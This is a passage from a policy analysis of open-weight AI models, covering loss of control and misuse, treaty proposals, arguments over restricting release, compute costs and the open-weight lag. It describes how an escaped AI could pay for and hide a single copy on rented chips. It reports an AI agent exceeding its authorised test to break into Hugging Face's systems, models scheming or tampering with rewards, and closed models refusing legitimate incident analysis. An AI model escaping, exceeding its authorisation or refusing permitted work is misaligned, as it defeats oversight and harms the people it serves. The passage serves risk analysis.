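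A small firm might give an agent built on an open model access to its accounts and leave it to trade without logs or supervision. Because the firm intends no harm, a failure there would be a loss of control, even though the firm got the model through open release, the route usually associated with misuse. *Open Questions On Open Weights* traces both risks to the lack of central control over published weights, which means nobody can permanently secure them against either a terrorist or the AI itself.

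Dickson also gives reasons to doubt that the leading companies would warn others in time. When he wrote, Anthropic probably had the strongest commitments to disclosure, but it promised only summaries of its tests and safeguards for deployed models, and nothing about models still in development. Even an honest company might not know what to report, because researchers disagreed about whether experiments in which models schemed or tampered with their own rewards were cause for concern. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control, wrote in 2024 that he had become more cynical after the debate over a Californian AI bill, in which experts could not agree on what the bill's text said.

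If a warning did come, one developer could still ignore it. Dickson argues that once the public has a single powerful open model, the risk of losing control is roughly the same as if every model of that class were open. Restraint by the other developers would then achieve very little. This is the weakest-link problem that, under the simple hypothesis, applies only to misuse. Solving it would likewise require every supplier state to join the agreement.

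He doesn't conclude that states should ban open models, because he values them as a check on the power of the largest companies and doubts that a ban could work soon. Businesses in a country with strict rules could use the models through subsidiaries elsewhere. Weights would also leak. In early 2023 Meta gave one of its Llama models to approved researchers, and within a week somebody had posted it for anyone to download. Decades of anti-piracy laws have not removed pirated films from the internet, and enforcing a ban on weights more strictly might require surveillance of private computers. His argument therefore makes a broad agreement seem more necessary but harder to achieve.

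He shows that many operators of open models would lack precautions. He argues less convincingly that their models would be capable enough for this to become a global disaster. That depends on whether a model six months or a year behind the frontier could escape and survive while stronger systems existed, and on whether the model stays as weak as it was when it was released.

### Abilities that appear after release

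A model's weights don't change after publication, but people find better ways to use them. Meta published its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. In February 2025 researchers released s1, a set of 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Training on it could cheaply teach an older model to work through problems in long steps. No tester could have drawn this ability out of the Llama model when it was published, because the method didn't exist yet. AI systems that refine other models, as Locus does, could speed up the search for such methods.

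A test for dangerous abilities measures only what people can get from a model at the time. They may find ways to get more from it afterwards, which researchers call later elicitation. This undermines any rule that lets developers publish whatever passes such a test, because publication can't be undone. The amount of computation used in training is a cruder measure, but it gives some idea of how much ability may still be undiscovered. This favours the approach in the MIRI draft, which limits large models without waiting for proof that they are dangerous.

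However, the draft's limit on further training would miss many of these improvements. Training even a model of 405 billion weights on 1,000 long examples takes roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, about a hundredth of the level at which monitoring begins. Better prompting methods require no training. Scher and colleagues expect the treaty's technical body to watch for such discoveries and lower the thresholds for new models if needed, but this would not affect the copies that people already have.

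### Whether stronger systems could contain weaker ones

The case for separate arrangements relies on stronger, well-controlled systems to contain any open model that escapes. These systems could find and fix the weaknesses an escaped model would exploit, detect its activity, and outcompete it for money and computing power.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made an argument of this kind. He was replying to another essay by Dickson, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”*, which criticised that scenario of very rapid AI progress for leaving out open models. He imagined a minor laboratory publishing a model in 2028 as capable as the leading model of February 2027. By then, he thought, superintelligent systems would be at work throughout the economy and the military, and would probably discover any terrorist group that used the published model to build a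 bioweapon, though he said he was not confident.

Dickson (2026) objects in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* that this defence amounts to worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, backed by military force and set up within about two years. No single country could impose it on the others. He also thinks the danger is arriving before the defence, since leading models can already help with some of the laboratory work behind biological weapons and the defending superintelligences don't exist.

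His objection is strongest against the example Kokotajlo chose, in which defenders must find one small group before it releases a pathogen. An escaped AI system that needs many computers to keep running would leave more traces, giving a stronger AI system more chances to stop it. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be enough in every case. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may permanently favour the attacker. In other areas, such as cybersecurity, defenders might eventually win but suffer badly in the years before they had secured everything.

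A halt also conflicts with using stronger systems for defence, which requires someone to keep building more capable models and to keep them under control. The treaty would forbid building them. During a long halt, defenders would still have the best models from before it began and most of the world's chips, but their lead would shrink as people got more out of open models already in circulation. Someone who expects the leading companies to control their next systems has good reason to prefer the defence, while someone who doesn't will see those systems as the greater danger.

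### Cost and political will

The halt would have serious drawbacks even if it worked. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people would lose the benefits of more capable general-purpose AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections might expose commercial or military secrets. Industry and financial markets would suffer losses. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence with almost no public oversight. That comparison carries weight only for those who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, and it is a weak argument against a narrower agreement with fewer drawbacks.

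They judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. But they think leaders who understood the risk would act, and they sketch a gradual route. It begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Later stages would add verification and more members.

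A gradual start is easier to negotiate, but the plan gets harder to carry out while states wait. Companies install more chips, governments may build secret facilities, and developers publish more models that states cannot recall. A halt that might have needed only controls on training could then also need controls on running models, more participating states, and much closer inspection.

A single regime could consist of several agreements. Scher and colleagues expect that separate agreements would cover different parts of their draft, as happened with nuclear weapons. States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency through a 1956 statute, limited the spread of nuclear weapons through a treaty that took effect in 1970, and left cuts in the US and Soviet arsenals to later treaties between the two countries.

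## The case for open release and stronger defences

Dividing the regime into several agreements would not bring back a model that people have already downloaded. Supporters of open release therefore argue that capable models will reach people who want to do harm with them, however many states join, and that trying to prevent this will take the same models away from defenders and from countries that cannot train their own. They want governments to work on making attacks fail instead.

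### How restriction could increase the danger

The most detailed case that restriction backfires comes from Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, he argues that when states restrict access to open models "without governed alternatives", such as subsidised use of monitored cloud services, they may simply move risk to places where nobody can see it.

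He starts from the distribution of chips. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that rent out computing), and 30 of them offer the chips that AI needs. The United States and China together have 49 regions with these chips, and the rest of the world has 52. A country without them cannot train a capable model, but its universities and ministries can download a small open one and adapt it on ordinary servers. If they lost that option, they would still want AI, so some would send their data to foreign companies and others would turn to smuggled chips or to providers under looser rules.

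As evidence that people evade such limits, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. He argues that banning open weights would leave a basic weakness in place, because users can strip the safeguards from some closed models too. Researchers stripped them from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20.

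This evidence supports a narrower claim than the title of Gomes's paper. The smugglers evaded chip controls, and the employees broke workplace rules. Neither case shows that a ban on publishing weights would leave attackers as well equipped as before. OpenAI can also screen or close its fine-tuning service, whereas nobody can screen or stop the fine-tuning of a downloaded model. Gomes accepts that limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities.

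Gomes instead proposes an international regime in which new AI chips would contain tamper-resistant modules. These would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered machines and report periodically to an oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The regime would need the cooperation of chipmakers and the states where they work, so Gomes rejects a ban on open weights but not broad agreements. But he also observes that people now run compact open models on consumer hardware, which a regime built around data-centre chips would not cover. Older chips without the modules would also stay in use for years.

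### What enriched uranium made possible

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that the nuclear regime offers much of a model. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that enforcing it took decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is very hard to avoid.

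They see no equivalent for AI, whose core techniques are well known. Like Toner, they expect lasting restrictions to become more and more intrusive. A government would first bar open weights, then control access to capable closed models, and perhaps eventually limit where AI researchers may travel. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still make these restrictions ineffective, and the damage would be greater in a society that had relied on restriction and built few defences.

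The US government tried something similar in the 1990s, when it imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions later rolled back the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Both Gomes and the Knight essay use this example. It shows how hard it is to contain software, but it is a poor guide to how much harm would follow if containment failed, because encryption mostly protects people, whereas some AI capabilities would mostly help an attacker.

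The claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is true of published models and older capabilities, but not of frontier training, where the MIRI plan uses chips as the bottleneck.

States may also be able to limit the supply of new open models. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on advanced AI, described in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The draft's technical thresholds include 10²⁶ FLOP of computation, two trillion parameters (roughly, weights) and a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The rules were still a draft, open for consultation until 15 November, and the ministry described them as limited in scope. If China adopted them and applied them to published weights, one government could hold back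 some of the most capable open models. Smaller models that later matched their ability would fall below the size thresholds.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should not withdraw from open models on its own, because Chinese models would replace American ones around the world. He also argues that withdrawal would make diplomacy harder. A joint safety standard would limit both countries' industries if both published frontier models, but if only China did, Beijing could see an American proposal for such a standard as an attempt to cripple a competitor. His case for openness is therefore also a case for a US–Chinese agreement on how to release models.

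### The industry letter and Anthropic's answer

In July 2026, technology companies published a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), after reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed at the start. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although they offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The letter had more than 70 signatories within days, and Microsoft, which hosts it, counted more than 270 by 3 August.

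The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control over published copies. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also expect many independent teams to find and fix faults that a single company would miss. Closed models can also be breached, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and a society that depends on a few of them is vulnerable if any one fails.

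Much of the letter is about cost, competition and American leadership. It covers cyberattacks but not biological weapons. Many of the companies that signed sell chips, cloud services or products that benefit from free models, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about the balance of risks.

A July 2026 incident at the hosting site Hugging Face is better evidence. An autonomous AI agent broke into the company's systems, and staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that commercial closed models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that they ran themselves, which also kept sensitive records inside the company. This is one case without a controlled comparison. Instead of open release, a closed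 provider could give identified responders emergency access or a private copy of its model.

Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post on 27 July that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute.

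Amodei proposed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He wrote that the tests would have to be global to work, with China taking part, so his position still needs a broad agreement, though one about testing. He also wanted tests to settle whether openness favours attack or defence. They can answer only part of that question, because they can measure what a model enables an attacker to do but not how long a hospital takes to install a patch.

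### Avoiding, defending and remedying

If capable models are going to spread, governments need a way to find protections that don't depend on stopping the spread. Bernardi and colleagues offer a framework that traces how a technology leads to damage. Someone develops a capability, it becomes available to others, someone uses it, the use causes a first harm, and wider damage follows. They take the first two steps as given and look for ways to interrupt the rest.

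They illustrate it with a criminal who uses a language model to write deceptive emails to an arms manufacturer's staff. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for example by hiding staff contact details or making punishment more likely. Defence makes the attempt fail, perhaps because software flags the message or because no employee can open sensitive files without a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the damage after a theft, for example if the company has kept false documents among the real ones so that a foreign buyer can't tell which designs to trust.

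None of these measures depends on where the criminal got the model, so they appeal to people who think it will spread anyway. But institutions must carry them out in time. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. They note that societies took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking, and warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond and that some damage may be permanent. For these reasons, they present adaptation as a complement to controls on development and release, and recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages to give society more time.

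Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan similarly admit that the US federal government is not known for being good at these. The systems they consider under-defended include schools, hospitals and power grids.

### Whether release helps defenders more than attackers

Commey frames the dispute as a question of whom a restriction delays. When a developer withholds a model, people look for substitutes through theft, distillation or foreign releases. If a group finds substitutes at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Publication at that point helps only groups that still lack a substitute, so a group's expected gain is q × e^(−λt), where q is the model's usefulness to that group.

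Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, publication would have added 39% of the model's usefulness for the attackers and 50% for the defenders, so withholding it would have deprived the defenders of more. If the rates are instead 0.2 and 1.5, publication adds 3.7 times as much for the attackers as for the defenders. In either case, opportunists, who lack the means to steal or distil a model, gain nearly its full usefulness from publication, and a restriction delays them most.

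Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, early access for chosen defenders followed by release in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and release with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, because nobody has measured the inputs. When he allowed a wider range of assumptions, permanent control did best almost as often as safeguarded release. His results do not support a general rule for or against publication.

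The same model shows when a head start like the one Toner recommends would be useful. If chosen defenders take two years on average to install protection and attackers find a substitute in three months, a one-year head start has only an 11% chance of protecting anyone before the attackers catch up. If the defenders take about five months and the attackers about a year, the chance rises to roughly 70%. Some open developers already give defenders a head start. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the nonprofit-minded enterprise Concordia AI, reports that vetted security partners received access to GLM-5.3 first and that the weights were released later, after safety evaluations.

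The history of cybersecurity gives defenders some hope. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download them, and defenders made good use of them because they had deeper access to their own systems. Once a flaw is found, however, somebody must still write, test and install a repair. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) explains that open models replace access fees with the costs of computing, engineering and checking results. Defenders must also block every route of attack, since an attacker needs only one that works. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage in the short term.

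Biology is a harder case for open release. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the physical steps an attacker must still complete, whereas Amodei's example assumes the materials are easy to get. If the materials stay scarce and suppliers screen their customers, a published model adds less danger. Otherwise, no defence on the scale of a vaccination campaign could be ready within a few months of publication, so even a short delay in releasing the model would be very valuable.

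Tse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about open models in general. Publication lowers the overall risk only if defences improve and spread faster than attackers gain access, so the same model may be acceptable in a well-prepared society but too dangerous in a less prepared one. But developers cannot restrict published weights to well-prepared societies, so a release that makes sense for a country with strong hospitals and security teams also reaches attackers whose targets are in countries without them.

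### How far this view covers loss of control

Nearly all of this argument is about misuse. The industry letter does not mention loss of control, and none of the five threats Gomes lists is an AI evading its operators. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, but they would add it if such evidence appeared. This does not address Dickson's worry about careless operators, which is about what people will do with open models more capable than those available so far.

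Some defences would help against both misuse and loss of control. A repaired server, for example, is harder for either a criminal or an AI agent acting on its own to break into. The main intruder at Hugging Face was an internal OpenAI research model that had gone beyond its authorised test, so an open model helped investigate a failure of control over a closed one.

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to loss of control, but only to the passive kind, in which people gradually hand decisions over to AI. They suggest limiting the automation of high-stakes decisions, requiring human oversight, and removing AI systems that decide badly. These measures work only while people can still overrule the system. If a system resisted removal, society would have to rely on hardened targets and whatever precautions its developer had taken. A state could therefore accept the whole case for open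 release and still want an agreement on how frontier developers test and contain their systems before anyone else can use them.

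## How much computing a dangerous model needs, and how soon it spreads

An agreement among the few states that host frontier developers covers a dangerous system only while nobody elsewhere can build or run it. Nobody knows how large a model must be before it could escape its operators or guide a novice through making a weapon. But developers publish enough about existing models for outsiders to work out how much computing a model of a given size needs, and roughly how soon others could afford it.

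### Running one copy

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer must hold all the model's weights in the memory of its AI chips, so the size of the weights file determines the minimum number of chips. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory. Developers can shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, for example at 4 bits, so that two weights fit into one byte.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B has about 120 billion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 60 GB (120 billion × 0.5 bytes), so the model fits on one H100 and leaves about 20 GB for the text it is working on. An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Running the model for a day at that price costs about $71 (24 × $2.95).

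Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much larger. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which NVIDIA (2026) lists in a 4-bit format. By the same arithmetic, they take up 1.4 TB, or the memory of 18 H100s (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5). Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips, measured the actual file at 1.56 TB, which would take 20 H100s to hold, and running the model requires additional memory.

In practice, people run Kimi K3 on newer chips with more memory. Lambda used 16 B200s, and NVIDIA tested the model on eight GB300s. A user on Moonshot AI's page for the model described a setup with 16 H200s, where the weights filled about 103 GB of each chip's 141 GB. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a setup guide for a widely used program for serving models, also lists the B300 as suitable, and the same user described eight B300s as the intended single-machine setup.

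| Model and chips | Rent per hour (arithmetic) | Rent for a year (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B on one H100 | $2.95 | $26,000 |
| Kimi K3 on eight B300s | 8 × $10.85 = $87 | $760,000 |
| Kimi K3 on 16 H200s | 16 × $6.88 = $110 | $960,000 |
| Kimi K3 on 16 B200s | 16 × $9.52 = $152 | $1.3 million |

These prices are rough. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that in mid-October customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in completed rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53. According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price to $4.50 on 1 October, but its H200s, at $5.40, were cheaper than the figure in the table. Any one bill could easily be 50% higher, but that wouldn't change who can pay it.

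Someone who only wants answers needs the chips for a short time. Suppose a person asks Kimi K3 twenty questions a day and each reply is 2,000 tokens long (a token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of one). On the 16 H200s, a single request ran at 16.8 tokens a second, so the day's 40,000 tokens would take about 40 minutes and cost around $73 in rent (40,000 ÷ 16.8 = 2,381 seconds, at $110 an hour). Setting up the machines is harder than paying for them. The user had to abandon one serving program because of a memory fault and fix two other problems before the model would start. But a competent engineer can do that work, and the user then posted the scripts.

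The H200 setup also shows a gap in rules that count only computing speed. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have too little memory (16 × 80 GB = 1.28 TB) to run Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model released by July 2026. Sixteen H200s can run it and stay within the limit, because an H200 has far more memory than an H100 but computes at about the same speed. Inspectors concerned with serving models would have to count memory too.

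### Running thousands of copies

An attacker probing thousands of companies at once, or an AI system trying to spread, needs much more computing. Lambda's 16 B200 chips handled 32 requests at once and produced 298 tokens a second in total, about nine per request. A thousand agents writing continuously at that speed would need 32 such groups, or 512 chips (1,000 ÷ 32 = 31.25, rounded up). At $9.52 per chip per hour, they would cost about $4,900 an hour, or about $43 million a year.

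The true figure is probably lower. Agents spend part of their time waiting for web pages and programs, and Lambda's setup ran far below the hardware's limit. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its weights into blocks, or experts, and uses only some of them for each token, so 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are active at a time. A chip performs roughly two operations for each active weight, or about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A chip doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second could in theory produce almost 5,000 tokens a second. Lambda's chips each produced about 19 (298 ÷ 16) while also reading the users' input. Much of the difference is time spent moving data between memory and chips.

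Bigger installations waste less of that time. Hyperstack, another cloud company, says that Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more chips to serve the model. If better engineering made each chip ten times as productive, a thousand agents would still need about 50 B200s.

Tracking chips could therefore hamper a large automated operation, as supporters of compute security argue, but only if the authorities look for fairly small clusters. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences when data centres outside the United States provide Chinese companies with computing above a threshold of about 750 H100s, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The 16 H200s in the user's report served 54 requests at once, at under three tokens a second each. A rule that applied the US threshold to everyone would miss a cluster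 of 750 such chips, which could run about 2,500 agents at that speed (750 ÷ 16 × 54 = 2,531).

Running a model costs the same whether the operator is a criminal or an AI system that has copied itself out of its data centre. An escaped system the size of Kimi K3 would have to steal or earn about $87 an hour to keep one copy running on rented chips. Such a small bill would be fairly easy to hide among those of a cloud company's other customers. Running a thousand copies would give investigators far more payments and machines to find. The hypothesis is therefore right that serving a model on a large scale needs a large site, but running a single copy does not, and one copy might be enough for a biological plot or for an escaped system to survive.

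### Training from scratch

Someone without access to the weights would have to train a model, which mainly requires performing enough operations. An H100 chip can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. In their cost estimates, Scher and colleagues assume that developers get half the peak speed at that precision, or about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take almost two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or 723 days) and about a week to reach 10²² FLOP.

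The table extends this calculation to larger clusters and to 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in China's draft export rules and a reasonable stand-in for the scale of recent frontier training. All its figures are calculated from the same assumption, with rent at $2.95 an hour.

| Size of run | 16 H100s | 750 H100s | 100,000 H100s | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7 days | 4 hours | 2 minutes | $8,200 |
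| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 15 days | 3 hours | $820,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 years | 11 weeks | 14 hours | $4.1 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 198 years | 4.2 years | 12 days | $82 million |

The third row is roughly the amount of computing OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. They put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. A developer who had the data and knew exactly what to do could therefore repeat either run with a few million dollars' worth of rented chips. The real cost is higher because developers also pay staff, clean data and run many experiments before the final run, and because very large clusters lose time to faults.

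The two-year figure could easily be too low. A less skilled team might get only 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each chip, and would then need about five years. Training also takes much more memory than running a model, because the computer has to store several extra numbers for every weight. A common method uses about 16 bytes a weight, so 16 H100s could train a model of only about 80 billion weights (1.28 TB ÷ 16 bytes) unless the team moved part of the data to slower memory. The same chips could easily run gpt-oss-120B, but the team would struggle to train it on them.

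Nobody outside Moonshot can do the same calculation for Kimi K3, because the company hasn't disclosed how much text it used. A standard rule of thumb is six operations per active weight per token, or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for every trillion tokens (arithmetic: 6 × 104 billion × 1 trillion). At that rate, Kimi K3 would have passed 10²⁴ FLOP before finishing its second trillion tokens, and large models are usually trained on many trillions. Even without memory limits, 16 H100s would need about 15 months for each trillion. One rented machine can run a model like this, but training it takes so much more computing that only a well-equipped company can do it.

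### How quickly the requirement falls

For any given level of ability, the gap closes as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, it falls a hundredfold in ln 100 ÷ ln r years. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² after about 4.2 years. A project that would take 16 H100s two years today would then take them about a week.

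The result depends heavily on the rate. A hundredfold fall would take about 2.6 years at sixfold a year and 1.7 years at sixteenfold. Moonshot reports a slower pace. It says that Kimi K3 makes about 2.5 times better use of training computation than Kimi K2, released a year earlier, and at that rate the same fall would take five years. A developer's claim about its own product is weak evidence, and this one may leave out gains from better data, but it is close to the threefold estimate.

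Latecomers may do better than either figure, because they know which methods worked, can read the leaders' papers, and can distil stronger models. But the yearly rate is an average over tests that models have already passed. Researchers infer it by comparing how much computation different models needed to reach similar scores, and a model can match another on a test while being worse at long, unfamiliar work. Nobody has measured the rate for the abilities that matter most here, such as planning a biological attack or evading an operator. A treaty body that relied on a single figure could easily be wrong by two years in either direction.

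A group with only a few chips would finish sooner if it waited before starting. At the threefold rate, a project that would take a team with 16 H100s two years (723 days) if it started now would take eight months (241 days) if it started a year later. Including the year's wait, the team would finish in 606 days, about four months sooner. This is another reason for a treaty body to keep lowering its limits.

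Money is a less reliable guide than computation because chip rents change. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents had risen since January 2026 by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. If a team needs a third of the computation but pays 35% more per unit, its bill falls by 55% instead of 67% (1.35 ÷ 3 = 0.45). With the H200's 160% increase, the bill would fall by only 13%.

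The price of using a finished model still fell. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November that the price of tokens had dropped nearly 60% since May. At the same time, customers renewing rentals of older chips were paying up to twice their original rate. A chip shortage can therefore slow the spread of training for a year or so without making it much harder to use models that others have trained.

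Models that run on less hardware have the same effect. In November the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and claimed that it matches models with two to three trillion. At 4 bits a weight it would need 375 GB and fit on five H100s, or comfortably on one standard machine with eight (750 billion × 0.5 bytes = 375 GB; 375 ÷ 80 GB per H100 = 4.7). Eight H100s rent for about $24 an hour. If the claim is right, the cost of running something like Kimi K3 fell by nearly three quarters in four months, though here again a company is describing its own product.

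### The open-weight lag

An attacker has little reason to wait years for training to become cheap if a capable developer publishes the weights first. The attacker's wait then depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. Researchers usually measure this lag by choosing a test and counting the months from when a closed model first reached a given score to when an open-weight model matched it.

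Recent estimates put open models around half a year behind closed ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives six months. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy cites seven months for Chinese models, but that figure compares countries, and not all Chinese models are open.

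Kimi K3's lag behind the leading models depended on the task. Moonshot made the model available to customers on 16 July, and within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding (building the visible part of websites), according to The Wire China (2026). On that task there was briefly no lag. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* places the model just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Moonshot published the full weights on 27 July, as Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, so customers had a monitored version for eleven days before anyone could download the model.

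Many of the scores behind such comparisons come from developers. NVIDIA's listing for Kimi K3 gives Moonshot's own results, which were obtained at maximum reasoning effort and with different software setups for different coding tests. Some developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. Both practices would make the lag look shorter than it is for work that no test covers. A four-to-seven-month lag on cyber tasks also doesn't show how long the lag is in biology, where a model's usefulness may depend on knowledge that its developer removed from the training data or never had.

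The published figures are also too short because researchers normally count from the day a closed model reaches the public, when its developer may already have been using it internally for weeks or months. This hardly matters for misuse, since outsiders can't use a model they don't have. But an agreement that made the company report warning signs could give everyone else that extra time, which matters a great deal for loss of control.

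People can start using an open model at different times. Anyone who can rent eight B300s could use Kimi K3 from the first day, and so could anyone willing to use a commercial host, which might keep logs and block requests. A person with a single 80 GB card would have to wait until a model about a twentieth of the size could do the same work. Z.AI's claim about GLM-5.4 suggests that developers can cut the size by a factor of about three or four. Shrinking it enough to fit on a single card might take another year or several, but there is too little evidence to say. A serious criminal group would not need to wait for a model that small.

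### What chip rules and blocks on distillation do to release dates

The half-year average comes from a period when Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips abroad and collect answers from American models fairly freely. Both became harder in late 2026. The Reuters report in The Business Times, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans, describes the first effects.

Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion weights, in November, but missed the date. One source said this was partly because American companies had become better at defending against distillation, and that the new US rule on overseas computing could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot depends even more on foreign data centres because it rents the chips it trains on. It expects the time between major releases to grow from six months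 to twelve or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, and one source thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not arrive until around the middle of 2027.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation has a quicker effect than limiting remote computing, because it interferes with post-training, which developers use to produce updates between flagships. Limits on remote computing affect pre-training, so they should show up later, in the flagships. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies when the rule took effect have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, which the US Commerce Department will decide case by case. Late 2026 is therefore too early to judge the rule by the models released.

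Adding months between releases adds about half as many months to the average lag. Suppose that each new Moonshot flagship arrives five months behind the leaders, which keep advancing while Moonshot works on the next one. With a release every six months, Moonshot's best published model is on average eight months behind (5 + 6 ÷ 2). With one every twelve months, it is eleven months behind (5 + 12 ÷ 2). The lag would therefore grow by three months if Moonshot were the only open developer and each release caught up as far as before. Other developers will publish in between, which shortens the lag. But if the loss of chips also makes each flagship weaker, the lag could grow by considerably more.

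Developers are already looking for ways round both measures. Moonshot has been trying to rent computing in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. According to one of the sources, it turned to models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to distil from. Blocking distillation therefore works only about as well as the protections at the least careful of the leading companies. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation, and said in July that it came from changes to the model's design. If so, blocking distillation will slow Moonshot less than the sources suggest.

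Chinese chips are the bigger unknown. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported in August that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's processors. More than a year later, the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that China still struggled to supply enough computing for training, though Z.AI and DeepSeek were working with Huawei on the problem. He called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, the delay from the US rule will be temporary.

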